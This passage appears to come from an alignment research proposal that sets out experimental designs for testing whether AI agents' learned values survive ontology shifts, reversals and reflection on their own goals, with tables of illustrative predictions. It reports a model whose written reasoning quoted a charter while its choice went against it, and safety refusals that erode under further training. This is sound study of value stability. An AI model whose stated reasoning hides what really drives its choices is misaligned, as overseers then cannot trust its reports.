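A failed swap is hard to interpret because retraining can change a network's whole internal code, so the old activations may no longer work in the retrained network. Researchers can check for this by asking the network to name the stone. If the swap makes it name diamonds in the old way but not pursue them, the swap has restored the concept but not the value.

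Brown and Young have made the best forecasts so far, but they worked from training history without examining the network. Their method also works on types of training history they didn't use to fit it. Other researchers have swapped goals that came from a prompt. Combining forecasting and swapping for learned values would be new.

A less resource-intensive variation could use Nutter and colleagues' technique, which stores a new belief as a separate set of weight changes that researchers can add to a model at any strength. They could apply the changes at 25%, 50% and 75% strength and see which values shift first. Removing the changes completely restores the original model, so that step would test nothing.

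### Design 5: reverse the shift

In this design, researchers restore the agents' old ontology and test whether the value returns too. After the shift, they train the agents for 0, 1,000 or 10,000 more steps under the new ontology, then retrain them on the old material until a manipulation check shows that they are using the old categories again.

If B is the rate at which an agent chose diamonds before the shift, S the rate after it and R the rate after the reversal, then recovery is

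(R − S) / (B − S).

An agent that went from 90% to 50% and back to 80% has recovered 75% of its loss. The formula makes sense only for values that fell substantially. Some of those values will have scored low on the first test by chance and will seem to recover when tested again, so researchers should use one set of trials to select the damaged values and another to calculate S.

| View | What it expects | What would count against it |
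|---|---|---|
| Fragile-values | Partial recovery that varies from run to run | Nearly full recovery in almost every run |
| Co-adaptation | Quick recovery after a short stay in the new ontology, then slower recovery that needs rewards after a long one | No recovery even with rewards |
| Natural-abstraction | Full recovery of values for natural categories, however long the stay | Lasting damage to those values |
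| Mechanism-based | Recovery only where the old input returns and the value's connection to it is intact | Recovery without the old input, or none with both in place |

An agent that returns to choosing diamonds 90% of the time may still differ from the original agent in ways its choices don't show. Lu and colleagues compared models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining came from different sources. After instruction training, the models behaved almost identically, scoring within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusal and capability. But after the same preference training, the model that had finished pretraining on web text lost 32.2 points of refusal, while the one that had finished on safety text lost 24.0.

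The gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach those two models to find greatest common divisors. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in one and only 6.1 in the other.

Their models hadn't been through a shift and back, but the work suggests a test for design 5. Researchers should give the recovered agent and one that never went through the shift the same further training, on something unrelated to diamonds. If the recovered agent loses its diamond value faster, the recovery was incomplete. Such hidden differences may matter less in heavily trained models. The benefit of ending training with safety text fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same amount of text came after 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion.

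The main difficulty, as after an edit, is that the network may relearn the value, so the reversal should begin without rewards for diamonds. Researchers would add those rewards only in a separate arm, which would also include a network that never had the value for comparison.

### Design 6: vary reflection and model size

None of the designs so far tests Soares's expectation that learned values do not survive when an agent thinks about its own motives. To test it, researchers need language models of several sizes, trained on the same data and finetuned to have the same values. After the same shift in ontology, each model faces the same choices under four conditions: it answers immediately, reasons about something unrelated, reasons about the goals of a fictional agent, or reasons for the same length about its own goals and how they apply in the new ontology.

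| Share of values that survive reasoning about its own goals (all figures illustrative) | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares: reflection exposes conflicts | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| Turner: capable agents protect their values | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Ngo: early AIs are conservative | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Natural-abstraction: larger models have better concepts | 75% | 85% | 90% |

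If learned values survived equally well or better as both model size and reflection increased, that would count against Soares's prediction for models up to the largest size tested. A steady fall in survival would count against Turner's account and the natural-abstraction view, though Turner could reply that the largest model was still in the dangerous middle range. A steep fall would count against Ngo's expectation of conservatism.

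The co-adaptation view makes no firm prediction about how large the effect of reflection will be. But it gives little reason to expect reflection to repair a damaged value while the weights are frozen, so regular repairs would show that something other than co-adaptation can repair values. The mechanism-based view predicts that reflection will matter only if it changes which representations are active when the model chooses, so a large effect on choices without such a change would count against this view.

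Asking a model to re-examine its goals may suggest that it should change them. Researchers would need several neutral wordings, and would have to show that these don't change the values of an unshifted model. The model's written reasoning may also have little influence on its choice, as when Baines and colleagues' Gemma model quoted the charter and then picked the cheap crew.

Another problem is that a small model may never acquire the value whose survival researchers want to test. Baines and colleagues found that training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on documents about the charter had no effect on its behaviour, whether they used 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens.

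Small models also vary more from run to run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. Larger models' predictions later converged again, but smaller models' never did. If small models varied more between runs after an ontology shift, that wouldn't by itself show that their values were more fragile, so each model size needs its own comparison group without the shift.

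Published experiments have varied how long models think, but not about what they want. Slocum and colleagues told a model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering questions about implanted facts. Researchers could adapt these prompts fairly easily by replacing "is this fact true?" with "what do I want, now that this is true?"

### Which designs separate which views

The table ranks the designs by how well they separate the two camps.

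| Design | Fragile-values against robust-values | Co-adaptation against natural abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split a kind | Yes, by the spread between runs | Hardly |
| 3. Pace and order | Yes, in the gradual arm | Yes, in the sudden arm |
| 5. Reversal | Yes, by how fully values recover | Partly, by whether a long stay matters |
| 6. Reflection and size | Yes, but only up to the sizes tested | Weakly |
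| 4. Forecast and swap | Only indirectly | Partly, by when the swap stops working |
| 2. Natural and arbitrary categories | No | Yes |

Design 1 ranks first because the camps' predictions differ most there and the test doesn't require interpreting a network's internals. Design 3 can separate more of the views, but it ranks second because recency effects could produce several of the results it is meant to detect. Design 5 has a similar weakness, since relearning can be mistaken for recovery.

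Design 4 mainly tests the mechanism-based view, which could be correct whichever camp is right. It would still be the most useful design to a developer, who needs to know which of a system's values are at risk before retraining it. Design 2 is the only one that distinguishes solely between views within the robust-values camp.

Researchers could run much of design 3 on the networks from design 1. The third group of 100, which learns about the two kinds of diamond from the start, already covers the case where the world model comes before the value. Testing a gradual shift would take another 100 small training runs, in which the scale starts out very noisy and slowly becomes accurate.
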